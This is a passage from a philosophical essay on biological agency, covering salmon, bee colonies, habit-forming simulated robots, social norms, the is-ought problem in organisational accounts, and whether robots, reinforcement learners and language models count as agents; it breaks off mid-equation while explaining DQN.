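The alternative is to find a larger system that the salmon's journey maintains. Saborido and colleagues explained the function of sperm by treating parents and offspring as one organisation, and the same idea seems to apply here. Spawning produces young salmon, which later swim upstream to spawn.

This may be enough for functions, because a part can have a function in a system without controlling that system. Agency requires more, since the system with the norm must also regulate its own interactions. If the norm belongs to the lineage, the lineage should be the agent and the salmon one of its parts, as a heart is part of an animal. But nothing in the lineage as a whole registers that salmon are getting scarcer and makes the survivors swim harder. If the salmon is the agent, it acts on a norm that belongs to something else. That norm is less foreign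 to the salmon than a setting of 20 degrees is to a thermostat, because the salmon would not exist without earlier spawnings. But this explains the norm by ancestry, which the organisational account was meant to avoid.

It is also unclear where the larger system ends. Some salmon stray and spawn in a stream where they did not hatch. This does nothing for the population they came from, but it may help the species to survive a drought. Whether a stray has failed therefore depends on whether an observer chooses to treat the population or the species as the larger system.

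A honeybee colony is a better candidate. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, point out that in colonies of social insects, properties such as food supply and internal temperature arise from what the individuals do and then affect what they do next. This feedback keeps the colony within viable limits. Chemical markers distinguish members from outsiders, and guards defend the entrance. The individuals are so specialised that they cannot survive alone. On this view, a bee that dies defending the hive is like a white blood cell that dies defending the body.

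The comparison raises the question of whether the bee is still an agent. The human body makes some of its cells destroy themselves, and Stapleton and Froese ask whether it takes over their agency by doing so. They tentatively place insect colonies between flocks, which may be too loosely organised to have norms, and bodies, which may constrain their cells too tightly for the cells to be agents. Colonies may therefore be the clearest case in which both the parts and the whole are agents. Even so, an ant colony moves to a new nest only when each ant walks there. In *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart from Concepts of the Organism*, Mann also uses the honeybee to argue that the individual that acts need not be the organism.

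Counting larger systems works less well for people. Someone who jumps into a river to save a stranger's dog maintains neither her body nor her lineage. If we can answer that she maintains a society in which people help each other, we are so free to choose the system that no act could be a counterexample. Play raises a similar problem. It may train young animals to hunt and fight, but a kitten that dies the day after chasing its littermate's tail was still trying to catch the tail, although it gained nothing from the training. The reply is informative only if we can identify the system independently and show that it would run down without acts of this kind.

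### Habits with needs of their own

Enactivists have proposed habits as such systems. William James called animals "bundles of habit", and habits were long central to psychology. Behaviourists later reduced them to links between stimulus and response. The enactivist view is closer to the older one. A woman who plays the piano every evening keeps her fingers in practice, so playing goes well and she is more likely to play again the next day. If she stops for a year, both the skill and the inclination fade.

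*Sensorimotor autonomy* extends this idea to whole networks of habits. "Sensorimotor" refers to the loop in which an animal's movements change what it senses, and what it senses guides its next movements. A habit is autonomous to the extent that performing it helps preserve whatever makes the animal repeat it. According to *Attention is all they need* (2024), habits have their own conditions for persisting, which arise within a living body that also has to maintain itself. Habits depend on structures in the brain, body and surroundings, so the pianist's habit also needs a piano.

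Habits are therefore a source of norms other than metabolism. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* notes that people often choose one of several equally effective ways of doing something because it is habitual and comfortable. *Transforming Agency* (2024) goes further and describes a person as a mesh of habits that asserts its identity through particular actions. Barandiaran and colleagues had already written in 2009 that agency need not be subordinate to metabolism.

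### A robot that forms habits

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, compare a habit to a path across a field. Each walker flattens the grass, which makes the next person more likely to go the same way, and the grass grows back if people stop coming. Egbert and Barandiaran built a controller for a simulated robot on the same principle.

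The controller keeps a record made up of *nodes*. Each node stores a combination of sensor readings and motor settings that the robot has been in, and how they were changing at the time. When the robot gets into a similar state, nearby nodes make its motors change as they did before, and also pull it back towards the recorded path. If $\mu$ stands for the motor settings, then

$\dfrac{d\mu}{dt} = \dfrac{\sum_N \omega_N d_N (v_N + a_N)}{\sum_N \omega_N d_N}$

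where $d_N$ measures how close the robot's present state is to node $N$, $\omega_N$ is the node's influence, $v_N$ is the change in the motors that it recorded, and $a_N$ is the pull towards it. The robot thus follows a weighted average of what it did in similar situations.

A node's influence grows or shrinks with its weight $w$, which changes as follows:

$\dfrac{dw}{dt} = -1 + 10\, d_N$

The closeness $d_N$ is 1 when the robot is exactly at the node and practically 0 when it is far away. The weight therefore falls steadily unless the robot returns. If the robot spends a tenth of its time exactly at the node and the rest far away, the weight's gains and losses cancel out. A node that the robot never revisits keeps about 15 per cent of its original influence after 1,000 units of time.

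In one experiment, the robot had one motor and one light sensor and could move only along a line. For 20 units of time, the researchers made it go back and forth on one side of a lamp. Then the controller took over, and the robot continued at about the same speed and distance. When the researchers moved it, it soon returned to the pattern.

A second robot had two wheels and two light sensors. The researchers trained it for 100 units of time to approach a lamp directly, to approach it while weaving from side to side, or to avoid it. Every 50 units, they moved it to a random place. The trained behaviour lasted longer than unreinforced nodes would have taken to lose most of their influence, because the robot kept returning to the states in which it had learned the behaviour.

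The third experiment involved no training. The controller started with 5,000 nodes from random walks, and regular patterns still emerged. One robot repeatedly drove round the lamp in a square with rounded corners, and others had habits that kept them away from it. Some habits did not last. For example, a robot that turned in tight circles drifted a little closer to the lamp each time until a different set of nodes took control.

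Egbert and Barandiaran stress that a habit is more than its nodes. If someone removes the lamp that a robot circles, the robot can no longer get into the same states, so its nodes fade and the habit ends, although the robot is undamaged. The habit therefore has its own condition, which is that the behaviour must return the robot to the same states often enough. The robot's body also affects which habits can meet this condition. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* compared robots with visual and auditory sensors in a later model and found that each kind of sensor favoured its own family of habits.

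### Is a habit an agent?

In *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, Egbert (2018) applied the three conditions of 2009 to patterns in a robot with this kind of controller. The candidate agent was a self-maintaining structure in the loop of sensing and moving, not the robot, whose simulated body persists no matter what the robot does. The structure's norm was its own viability. Egbert argued that certain structures of this kind qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to environmental changes in ways that benefit their viability. He compared this adaptation with both metabolism-dependent and metabolism-independent swimming in bacteria.

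The comparison is apt because a bacterium is a more convincing agent if its swimming depends on how well its metabolism is working. In the 2014 controller, a habit's condition affects behaviour only partly. If some nodes fade faster than others, the stronger ones dominate, and the robot may settle into a version of the habit that the new surroundings allow. But if all the nodes lose influence in the same proportion, the robot moves exactly as before, because $\omega_N$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, so the controller has no equivalent of hunger. It does add nodes where the old ones have become weak or sparse, but these record whatever the robot is doing, whether or not that preserves the habit.

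It would also be odd if a person contained separate agents for smoking, playing the piano and tying shoelaces. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether agency requires a self-regulating network of habits or only a single habit. The network seems the better choice. Habits in their model can help or exclude one another. For example, a robot that always avoids the lamp never enters the brightly lit states in which other habits might form. In a network, a habit can also fail by a standard other than its own persistence, as smoking does when it leaves a singer short of breath.

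Egbert and Barandiaran accept that habits can harm the organism that has them. This helps explain the smoker, who satisfies the habit's need at the body's expense. It is less helpful with the rescuer at the river, who may never have attempted a rescue before. The persistence of a habit also doesn't explain why someone would try to break it.

### Agents that revise what they do

To break a habit, a person has to notice how their actions are turning out and change them. Christensen and Hooker's *Self-directed Agents* makes this ability central. A self-directed agent anticipates how an interaction will develop and evaluates its own performance, so it can get better at reaching its goals and, in some cases, form new ones. A self-directed predator, for example, may vary its hunting strategy with the type of prey, the condition of the ground and its own hunger, whereas bumblebees adjust to one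 or a few such factors.

On this account, simple agency can develop into complex agency without a sudden change from survival to other purposes. What a young cheetah learns from going hungry still helps it survive. But once an animal judges its performance by a signal such as hunger, it can satisfy the signal without meeting the need behind it. For example, rats readily drink water sweetened with saccharin, which gives them no energy. Similarly, a kitten may chase a tail because chasing is rewarding in itself, whether or not it improves the kitten's hunting.

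If this is right, both replies to the original problem are partly true. An individual act need not help to maintain anything, but the ability to form goals depends on a body that maintains itself and on signals that usually track its needs. The drawback is that some acts now have two standards. A rat drinking saccharin meets the standard of taste but not that of nutrition. Taste is more plausibly the norm of the action, because the rat would stop drinking if the water turned bitter. The need for energy is still a norm for the rat, but this behaviour does not follow it.

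Salmon are harder to account for. One could say that a salmon follows signals such as the smell of its home stream, and that its goal is to reach the source. That goal gives the journey a standard for success, but it does not explain why the salmon has the goal, and no need of the salmon's own body seems to explain it either.

### Standards that come from other people

Human goals also depend on other people. In *Situated Agency*, McGann argues that the norms for these goals do not lie wholly inside individuals. One of his examples, from the philosopher Erik Rietveld, is a tailor cutting cloth. Whether she cuts well depends on the fabric, her tools, current fashion and how tastes are likely to change. In another, an architect looks at a model of a building and feels that a door should be higher. Training lets the architect notice this without comparing the door to a plan.

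McGann also draws on the psychologist Roger Barker, who set up a research station in a small American town in the 1940s to record what people did all day. About half of their behaviour was a response to something another person had just done. Barker also found that he could predict some of a child's behaviour better from the child's being in a drugstore, an arithmetic class or a basketball game than from the child's own tendencies. He called such places and their routines *behaviour settings*.

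Many of these settings maintain themselves through the people in them. If someone behaves badly in a committee meeting, the other members intervene and the meeting goes on. Coffee with friends is less rigid, and may change or break up when someone doesn't behave as expected. Even eating depends on such norms, since people tend to eat at socially appropriate times, not only when they are hungry.

Barker's findings show that settings shape what people do, but not that the norms belong to the settings. One can also predict a stone's path better from the shape of the hill than from the stone, and the hill has no norms. McGann's example of the tailor is stronger evidence, because nobody could judge her work by examining only her body and its needs.

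But a standard can come from outside an agent and still become the agent's own. A tailor gets her standard for a good cut from fashion, just as a thermostat gets its set temperature from a householder. The thermostat does not respond to whether 20 degrees is right for anyone, whereas the tailor notices that a sleeve looks wrong, cuts it again, and may lose customers if she does not. She has made the standard her own by learning to respond to it, and her way of life depends partly on meeting it. Stapleton and Froese add that people can let social norms override their own for a while and later return to their own. Social norms are therefore compatible with individual agency, as long as the individual can respond to falling short of them.

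### Groups, and people with machines

Some philosophers go further and treat the group itself as the agent. Tomczyk (2024) argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that both groups and combinations of a person and a machine can meet the three conditions of 2009, although neither is alive as a whole. Her examples of machines include smartphones and sensory substitution devices, which translate one sense into another. The person changes the state of the device, the device affects what the person does next, and together they achieve something the person could not have done alone. Tomczyk concludes that the pair sets its own boundary, is the source of its activity and has its own norm.

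She concedes that it is the human being who meets the conditions, but thinks it does not matter which part of the system does so. It does seem to matter, because if one part can meet the conditions for the whole, then a person with a walking stick is a new agent, and so perhaps is a bacterium with the drop of water around it. The 2009 definition also excludes a phone's circuits, because they do not run down without the person who uses them.

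Tomczyk allows observers some freedom in drawing the boundary. She cites Fred Cummins, who reconsidered the example of the kitten whose mother pulls it close for warmth. If we treat the family of cats as a single system, the movement comes from within it, and the family might qualify as an agent. Cummins fairly questions the choice of system, but his argument makes agency depend on an observer again, which the condition of individuality was supposed to prevent.

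It is hard to say what the parts of a group are. A club does not make its members the way a cell makes its enzymes. John Mingers raised this objection and added that members cannot mark a group's boundary, because people can leave a group or belong to several at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had proposed that a social system consists of communications, each of which gives rise to others, so the system would make its own parts. Mingers replied that Luhmann does not explain how communications arise from interactions between people.

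Tomczyk also discusses Dave Elder-Vass's example of a queue. A queue makes people behave in ways that no individual in it could bring about alone, and its rules come from the people in it. Elder-Vass takes this to show that the group has causal powers of its own. Tomczyk admits that it is hard to attribute a goal to a queue, and offers it only as an example of how group-level norms can affect a group's members. Groups that people form for a purpose seem more promising to her. But such a purpose starts out as the founders' purpose, much as a machine's purpose starts out as its designer's.

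### Rumours and traffic jams

If habits and committees can have norms, anything that keeps itself going may seem able to have them too. A rumour lasts because people repeat it, and each telling adds people who can pass it on. On a busy road, a traffic jam can last long after its cause has gone. Drivers brake when they reach the slow cars, which forces those behind them to brake too, while other cars leave at the front. The jam remains although the cars in it change, as a candle flame remains while its wax burns away.

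Both would end if the activity stopped, so they are precarious. But precariousness is only half of what gave the bacterium its norms. The bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism also responds when it is doing badly, whereas a shrinking traffic jam does nothing to attract more cars. A thermostat responds but does not depend on the result. Requiring both dependence and response excludes the jam and the thermostat without making biological survival the only possible norm.

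It is less clear whether flocks have norms. Simulated birds form a flock if each avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' speed and direction, and stays near the centre. Stapleton and Froese argue that such a flock cannot have norms, because the birds either follow these rules or there is no flock, so the flock cannot do better or worse. That seems too strict, because a flock can thin out before it breaks up, and birds at the edge turn back towards the others. But each bird makes the same kind of adjustment all the time, and the flock has no other way to respond when it is close to breaking up.

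If people exaggerate a rumour when interest in it fades, the tellers, rather than the rumour, are responding to its decline, and they do so because they want attention. More exciting versions of the story may also outcompete others, but this is selection among versions, not regulation by any one of them.

The same reasoning casts doubt on whether queues and committees are agents. When somebody pushes in, the people behind object because they would lose their places. Their objections preserve the queue, but each of them could leave it and still be an agent. A committee is a stronger candidate than a queue, since its members may also act for its sake. A honeybee colony is stronger still, because its members cannot live without it.

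Two people who meet in a corridor can create a self-sustaining pattern. Both step to the same side to let the other pass, then both step back, and each correction puts them in each other's way again. The pattern continues against the wishes of both, and it even responds to attempts to end it. Hanne De Jaegher and Tom Froese have studied self-sustaining social interactions. McGann reports that they deny such an interaction is itself an agent, because it is not the kind of thing that has a perspective, but he notes that they do not analyse the point in depth. The corridor case offers a simpler reason. The only responses in it are the two people's attempts to get past, and the pattern ends as soon as one of them stands still.

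## Does the need to survive really amount to a norm?

A bacterium can respond when it is doing badly, and a traffic jam cannot. But "badly" assumes that running down is a failure, and not just one more thing that can happen. The argument from self-maintenance went straight from facts about survival to a standard. Applied to the bacterium, with its missing premise as step 3, it runs:

1. A bacterium will cease to exist unless it takes in food.
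2. It exists only because of activities like this one, which its own organisation makes possible.
3. A system that depends on its own activities in this way ought to do whatever its continued existence requires. (Critics reject this step.)
4. So the bacterium ought to take in food, and it has failed if it does not.

Steps 1 and 2 are ordinary biology, and step 4 follows from the others. Step 3 often goes unstated because "must" can hide it. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda describes defenders as reasoning that certain effects must occur for the system to exist, so the system ought to bring them about. But "must" has two senses. Ice must stay below zero to remain ice, but it does nothing wrong by melting, whereas a driver who must stop at a red light does something wrong by ignoring it.

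### Plain facts about lasting

A hurricane lasts only as long as it draws in warm, moist air, and its own circulation helps to draw that air in. When it crosses a coast, it weakens and breaks up. Steps 1 and 2 are roughly true of hurricanes, with moist air in place of food, yet hardly anybody thinks a hurricane makes a mistake by going ashore. Defenders reply that it lacks closure of constraints, the network of lasting structures that rebuild one another in a cell. This difference is real, but it is another fact about what depends on what. If a few such facts do not add up to an "ought", it is hard to see why many more would. David Hume raised the general problem in the eighteenth century, when he complained that writers on morals pass from "is" to "ought" without explaining the change.

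Defenders can reply by weakening what "ought" means. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, describes the organisational view of normativity as the dependence of an organism's existence on its properties and activities, and calls the position "still contentious". Step 3 then becomes a definition, and "the bacterium ought to eat" just means that it will die if it doesn't. This makes the inference valid, but the definition needs a justification, because other outcomes also depend on the bacterium's feeding. Feeding slightly warms the surrounding water, so defenders must explain why the bacterium fails if it dies but not if the water stays cold.

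Survival is not an arbitrary standard for the cell. The cell must stay alive to feed again, whereas warming the water does little to bring about the next round of feeding. The cell is active today because its earlier activities kept it going, and once it is gone there are no activities left to judge. But a standard can apply to something without giving anyone a reason to meet it, just as a sentence can break the rules of Latin grammar even if nobody has a reason to speak Latin. Such a standard is probably enough for Christensen and Hooker, whose definition needs a way for simple organisms to succeed or fail, but not for anyone who thinks that a norm must bind the system as a promise binds a person.

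Fulda also objects that the conditions of existence are the wrong standard, because an animal can fail at something without dying. It can miss an insect it tries to catch, or its body can fail to lower its temperature slightly. Barandiaran and Egbert's maps of viability partly answer this objection, because a missed meal leaves an animal a little closer to the point of no return. But singing and growing an egg also use up reserves, and doing either is not in itself a failure. Since the maps show only how an activity affects the animal's viability, they don't show what the activity was for.

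There is also usually more than one way to survive. Suppose a bacterium is midway between two patches of food, either of which would keep it alive. Its survival requires neither patch in particular, so step 3 gives it no reason to swim to the left one or the right one. A defender can answer that it ought to reach one or the other. That seems right, but to judge the bacterium's response we need to know which options were open to it and which were good enough. Fulda points out that we can't tell from a causal account of how the system maintained itself what it would have done in other circumstances, or whether its response was appropriate.

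### Is survival good for the bacterium?

Filling the gap in step 3 by saying that survival is good for the bacterium adds an evaluation that the biology does not contain. Kauffman openly added it as a matter of definition, and Bedau thought that justifying it would take a theory of value.

It is hard to say what is good for some animals. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, discuss *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials. During the breeding season, the males mate so frantically that they become anaemic, pick up more parasites and bleed in the gut, and they die soon afterwards. Males lived longer when experimenters kept them away from females. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that one has to count offspring to find out whether the behaviour is adaptive. They say intuition cannot settle the question, even though a human observer would probably call the behaviour self-destructive.

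Counting offspring shows what selection favours, but not that reproducing is good for a male that dies as a result. The evolutionary standard therefore has the same gap as the organisational one if anybody uses it to say what benefits an organism. DiFrisco and Gawne can avoid the gap by speaking only of adaptations, and defenders of the organisational account can do so by speaking only of what keeps a system going. But then success no longer implies benefit, so a bacterium that finds sugar has met a standard without necessarily being better off.

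### Which organisation has to last?

Step 1 is about whether "it" will cease to exist, which assumes we know what counts as the same system. If an observer decides that, the observer also decides what the system ought to do. Cuciniello's paper partly defends the organisational account on this point. It separates a *minimal* version, in which a stable organisation maintains itself, from a *regulative* version, in which an organism also changes its organisation. Cuciniello defends the minimal version as an account of purpose, but explicitly does not defend its view of norms.

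The defence answers the philosopher Thomas Teufel's objection to Kant's idea that an organism is both cause and effect of itself. Teufel assumes that a whole becomes a different whole when its parts change, and that it can affect its parts only at a later time. Suppose a cell makes enzymes on Monday that replace its worn-out ones by Tuesday. Tuesday's cell has different parts, so on these assumptions Monday's cell has produced a successor instead of maintaining itself. If we insist that the two are the same cell, then the cell is a cause of its own causes. If we say that the cell is something other than the sum of its parts, we have given up ordinary mechanism. Teufel concludes that natural purposes are a myth. His objection also threatens the norm, because a cell can hardly meet a standard of survival if replacing an enzyme turns it into another cell.

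Cuciniello replies that the relevant parts are constraints, which form a whole through their relations to one another, not through the particular molecules in them. A cell whose molecules have been replaced is still the same whole if its ribosomes still make enzymes and the enzymes still help to make the membrane. The heart and lungs each keep working while they help to maintain the other, so it is a mistake to ask which acts first. One can therefore treat the activity of the whole network as occupying a single block of time. When a person loses a kidney, the other grows until it meets the needs of the organs that relied on both.

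This is a convincing reply for an organisation that stays the same. Cuciniello accepts that it makes the minimal version a theory of physiology, and that growth and metamorphosis are much harder for it to explain. A tadpole's own regulatory processes dismantle its gills and tail. If the tadpole's purpose is to maintain its present organisation, metamorphosis is a failure it brings on itself. If its purpose is to go on existing in some form, metamorphosis can be a success, but we then need to know why the frog is the same system as the tadpole.

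DiFrisco and Matteo Mossio propose that an unbroken causal process must link each organisation to the next, however much changes on the way. Leonardo Bich and Derek Skillings add that the organism's own regulation must guide the change. They hold that a tadpole's purpose is always its current organisation, not the future frog. They also doubt that a frog's development starts with the egg, because the dividing cells of an early embryo do not yet form one regulated system. Laura Nuño de la Rosa and Tiago Rama, by contrast, think that development has future goals that self-maintenance cannot account for. Cuciniello suggests that treating the whole life cycle as the system might reconcile some of these views.

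The tadpole's loss of its gills can therefore be a failure, a success or neither, depending on which organisation one chooses, and none of these proposals provides a fact about the tadpole that clearly settles the choice. The same problem arises with a goat that is born with two legs and survives. It is defective by the standard of what selection favoured in goats, but if the norm is to stay alive in whatever form it has, it is doing as well as any other goat. The choice matters less for a starving bacterium, because it will soon be dead whichever organisation one chooses.

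### A norm without the step from survival

The philosopher Denis Walsh and Fulda define agency by how an organism responds to its circumstances, rather than starting from survival. Their account uses three notions. A *goal* is a state that the organism tends to reach and keep across many conditions by adjusting its responses. Its *repertoire* is the range of responses available to it. An *affordance*, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, is a feature of the organism and its surroundings together that helps or hinders its pursuit of a goal. For example, glucose affords nourishment only to an organism whose metabolism can use it.

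On this account, an "ought" follows from a goal and the circumstances. When a cheetah is chasing a gazelle and the gazelle turns left, the cheetah ought to turn left too. The support for this claim is that the cheetah would have followed the gazelle if it had gone right, and would have done something else if it had had a different goal. An amoeba that hunts and engulfs smaller cells shows a similar pattern. In both cases, the hunt counts as a failure if the prey escapes, even if the predator survives, so the missed insect is no longer a problem.

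Fulda judges the two approaches by two requirements. *Causal location* means specifying, without using the concept of agency, which physical conditions make something an agent. *Explanatory indispensability* means showing that goals explain something that a description of causes leaves out. He thinks the organisational account meets only the first requirement, because it turns purposes into one more kind of cause. The dynamical account shows that goals are indispensable, but it doesn't locate agency causally, since it defines goals, repertoires and affordances in terms of one another and treats the organism's inner workings as a black box. Fulda accepts that this is circular and that it draws no strict line between agents and other systems.

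Fulda does not think this makes the account unscientific, and compares agency with viscosity. Honey and water consist of different molecules, but physicists can describe how both resist flow without mentioning the molecules. No particular number of molecules marks the point at which a collection becomes a fluid. He therefore proposes to merge the two accounts in two stages. Biologists would first define and identify agents by their behaviour alone, and would then use closure of constraints to explain how a cell's organisation produces that behaviour.

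The comparison with viscosity is a good argument that a large-scale property can be real even if many different mechanisms produce it. It helps less with norms, because a fluid's viscosity can't be wrong in itself. Oil may be too thick for an engine, but that is a failure only by the standard of whoever wants the engine to run. Fulda also says that if one pathway in a bacterium had failed, the bacterium would have used another response in its repertoire to reach the glucose. Claims like this need checking for each organism. This one is not always true of *E. coli*, since mutants without the protein CheY keep swimming without tumbling.

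On this account, it is also hard to tell which end states are goals. DiFrisco and Gawne object to all such definitions on the grounds that multicellular organisms tend towards death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, yet nobody thinks death is their goal. Fulda can answer that organisms do not adjust their responses in order to die. But we can say this only if we already know their goal, and we cannot identify it from affordances, because affordances are whatever helps or hinders it.

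Closure could settle the question by selecting the end states that keep the organism alive. Survival would then determine what the organism ought to do, but step 3 would still need an argument. Fulda's merger also rules this out, because in it closure explains how agents work rather than defining what they are.

### What do biologists want the word "agent" for?

The importance of step 3 depends on why one calls organisms agents. Okasha finds two reasons. Some writers propose that organisms really are agents, to say what sets them apart from other living things, such as tissues, species and ecosystems. Others treat organisms *as if* they were agents, because this helps to explain behaviour that natural selection has shaped. For example, when a female rat kills a malformed newborn, one can say that she knows it will not survive and does not want to waste resources on it, whether or not she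 thinks this.

Okasha also distinguishes four meanings of "agent":

| Meaning | What makes something an agent | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The immediate cause of what it does lies inside it | A dividing cell, a beating heart |
| Intelligent | It senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response | A thermostat, a plant growing towards light |
| Rational | Its choices are consistent enough to look like the pursuit of a single goal | A butterfly choosing where to lay eggs, if its choices are consistent |
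| Intentional | Its beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour | A person, and perhaps many other vertebrates |

The minimal meaning is weaker than the one used in work on biological autonomy, where even a minimal agent has to maintain itself. Even so, a rat acts as an agent when it moves its paw to a lever, but not when an experimenter moves the paw for it. A species isn't a minimal agent either, because extinction happens to it when its members die.

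Okasha thinks the rational or the intentional meaning fits as-if explanations best. The biologist Alan Grafen, for instance, argues that under many conditions selection leads organisms to behave as if they were choosing their traits to maximise a measure of fitness. Okasha prefers the intelligent meaning for the claim that organisms really are agents, since it covers flexible and goal-directed behaviour. But an animal's immune system is also an agent in this sense, so the meaning doesn't capture what is special about whole organisms. He suspects the missing ingredient is autonomy, which none of the four meanings includes.

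Commenting on Okasha's list in *Concepts of Agency*, Moss (2024) observes that the minimal meaning of agency involves no norm, while the intermediate ones involve norms of some kind. These norms need not be about survival. A butterfly that prefers plant A to plant B, B to C, and C to A falls short of rational agency even if its eggs hatch on all three. Anyone who treats organisms as if they were maximising fitness already has a standard, which comes from selection. Whether the need to survive amounts to a norm matters mostly to people who believe, as Christensen and Hooker do, that organisms really are agents because they are autonomous.

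### Does calling organisms agents help research?

DiFrisco and Gawne think biology gains nothing from the idea that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that if an organism's goal-directedness comes from past selection, it is what biologists already call adaptation. If it comes from mental representations of goals, it belongs to psychology and is present only in humans and perhaps a few other animals. On their view, this leaves no other kind of goal-directedness for yeast, ferns and mammals to share. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that agency is a psychological concept, and that extending it to all of biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to every living thing.

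DiFrisco and Gawne also raise the familiar problem that outcomes alone don't reveal goals. If a stem cell fails to specialise and dies, they ask, was dying its goal? Answering requires a detectable feature besides the outcome, and they doubt that anything but selection can supply one. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. Selection explains both what the insects are looking for and why they miss it, because the cue they respond to used to be a reliable sign of water. The organisational account has the same trouble with these insects as with the spawning salmon.

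The science writer Philip Ball argues in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that the critique rests on a category error, because agency is a phenomenon that selection and mechanisms produce, not a rival to explanations that cite them. Nobody thinks photosynthesis is an empty concept because one can describe its electron transfers one by one. Selection explains why animals get hungry, but not how hunger works or what a hungry animal will do next. A fox that sees a hare may leave it alone because it has cubs to look after or doubts it would succeed. Ball thinks a theory of agency should explain how organisms set priorities among their goals and resolve conflicts between them.

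Ball is right that natural selection doesn't replace an explanation of this kind. But DiFrisco and Gawne can agree, because they attribute the behaviour to complex feedback mechanisms that evolved by selection. They still disagree with Ball about whether foxes and microbes have enough in common for a general theory. Ball's example of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, does not help his case. He describes it as pursuing its prey through feedback between sensing and movement, but phages cannot propel themselves and mostly drift until they bump into a bacterium. White blood cells, which do chase bacteria, would have been a better example.

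DiFrisco and Gawne also object to the claim that a whole organism controls its own processes, because the control always turns out to come from particular parts, such as neurons or genes. Cuciniello replies that in the organisational account the whole is just its parts and their relations. DiFrisco and Gawne have granted that this may be a defensible form of holism.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, make a more modest case for talking about goals. Explanations that mention goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones, take less computation, and suggest hypotheses about how something works, though they may also leave things out. These benefits would be a good reason to use such explanations, but would not show that organisms have norms of their own.

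DiFrisco and Gawne set a fair test for a notion of agency that is distinct from adaptation. It should sometimes attribute different goals than an account based on selection would, and it should presumably lead to different predictions. The organisational account can meet the first requirement. Egbert and colleagues' simulated bacteria get away from a new poison before selection has had any chance to favour avoiding it, and by the standard of survival they succeed. It is less clear that the norm adds a prediction. The simulated bacteria leave because their metabolism controls how often they tumble, and a biologist who knew this could predict their movements without regarding death as a failure.

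## Do artificial systems meet these criteria?

When its battery runs low, a robot vacuum cleaner stops cleaning and heads for its charger. It can start from anywhere in the room and drive around a chair, but it will stop moving if it never reaches the charger. A starving bacterium behaves similarly when it swims towards sugar. Under the 2009 definition, the robot is also an agent only if it defines its own boundary, modulates its coupling with its surroundings and acts according to its own norm.

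Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, observes that philosophers usually ask whether a piece of behaviour is an action. For example, someone may raise her hand in greeting, or a magnetic pulse to her brain may raise it. Philosophers can skip the question of whether the system can act at all, because they mostly study healthy adults. With machines, that question has to come first. For six kinds of artificial system, the three conditions suggest these answers:

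| System | Draws its own boundary? | Modulates its coupling? | Generates the norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot | No | Yes | No |
| Robot with simulated needs | No | Yes | At most for a skill that would fade |
| Reinforcement learner | No | Yes | No, though it adjusts its behaviour to one |
| Language model with tools | No | Mostly | No |
| Self-moving oil droplet | No | Slightly | No |
| Protocell that makes its own parts | Yes | If its state controls its exchanges | Yes |

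### Robots with real and simulated needs

The robot vacuum cleaner modulates its coupling with the room whenever it turns its wheels, because this changes which part of the room it meets next. Its boundary is a factory-made casing. Its norm is harder to dismiss, because driving uses up charge and the robot can recharge only by driving to the charger, so driving and charging depend on each other. On a literal reading of the 2009 definition, the robot is an agent when it returns to its charger, and so is a burning candle.

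Closure of constraints gives a better reason to exclude the robot. A cell uses its food to rebuild the enzymes and membrane that allow it to feed, whereas electricity turns the robot's wheels without rebuilding them. The robot can also sit for months with a flat battery and work again once recharged, but this alone does not exclude it, since some bacteria form spores that can survive for years with hardly any metabolism. Unlike the robot, however, the bacterium made the spore's parts itself.

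In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) give a different reason for excluding robots. They describe an agent as something that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off a table, but not whether it sheds hair. People prescribe whether and how a Mars rover explores, so neither is up to the rover. Engineers could answer this objection by giving the rover more freedom, but even if it chose all its own destinations, it would still need others to replace its wheels.

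Many researchers once hoped that giving artificial systems bodies would make them agents. Rodney Brooks built robots that relied on close links between sensing and moving instead of a central model of the world, and in 1991 the founders of enactivism described this work as a fully enactive approach to AI. According to *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009), many researchers would no longer agree, partly because such robots do not produce and maintain themselves. Sensors and motors let a robot respond to a wall, but they are not enough to make the wall matter to the robot as well as to its designer.

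Engineers can also write needs into a robot's software. Suppose a program keeps a number called "sugar", which falls by one every second and rises while the robot is under a lamp. When the number is low, the program steers the robot to the lamp, and at zero it shuts the robot down. The robot responds to something like one of Ashby's essential variables. But its circuits don't run on this sugar, and a programmer could remove the need by deleting a line of code, whereas no such deletion would let a cell live without energy.

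A more demanding version would make the robot's skills fade as the number falls, so that a neglected robot forgets how to steer. Egbert and Barandiaran's habit-forming robots similarly had records that faded unless the robots repeated what they had done. The loss is real, since the contents of the robot's memory change, but it differs from decay in a cell. A stored number stays the same until the program subtracts from it, so the computer has to do work to make the skill fade, whereas a cell has to do work to stop its parts from decaying.

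Defenders of the organisational account cannot reject this case just because a programmer wrote the rule, since the account assesses a system by how it works now, not by who made it. They can reply that the skill has the need, not the robot, because the robot's chips and wheels last whether or not the skill does. The skill would then be a very small candidate for agency inside the robot.

### Is a reward a norm?

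A reinforcement learner receives a numerical reward after each action, and the total measures its performance. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) uses the example of DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. Its input was the screen pixels, its reward was the change in score, and it chose among the moves a human player could make.

The difficulty is that a move may earn nothing now but make a high score possible later. DQN handles this by estimating a value $Q(s, a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, which stands for the total reward it can expect to follow. After each move, it corrects the estimate in the direction of the error

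$R + \gamma Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$

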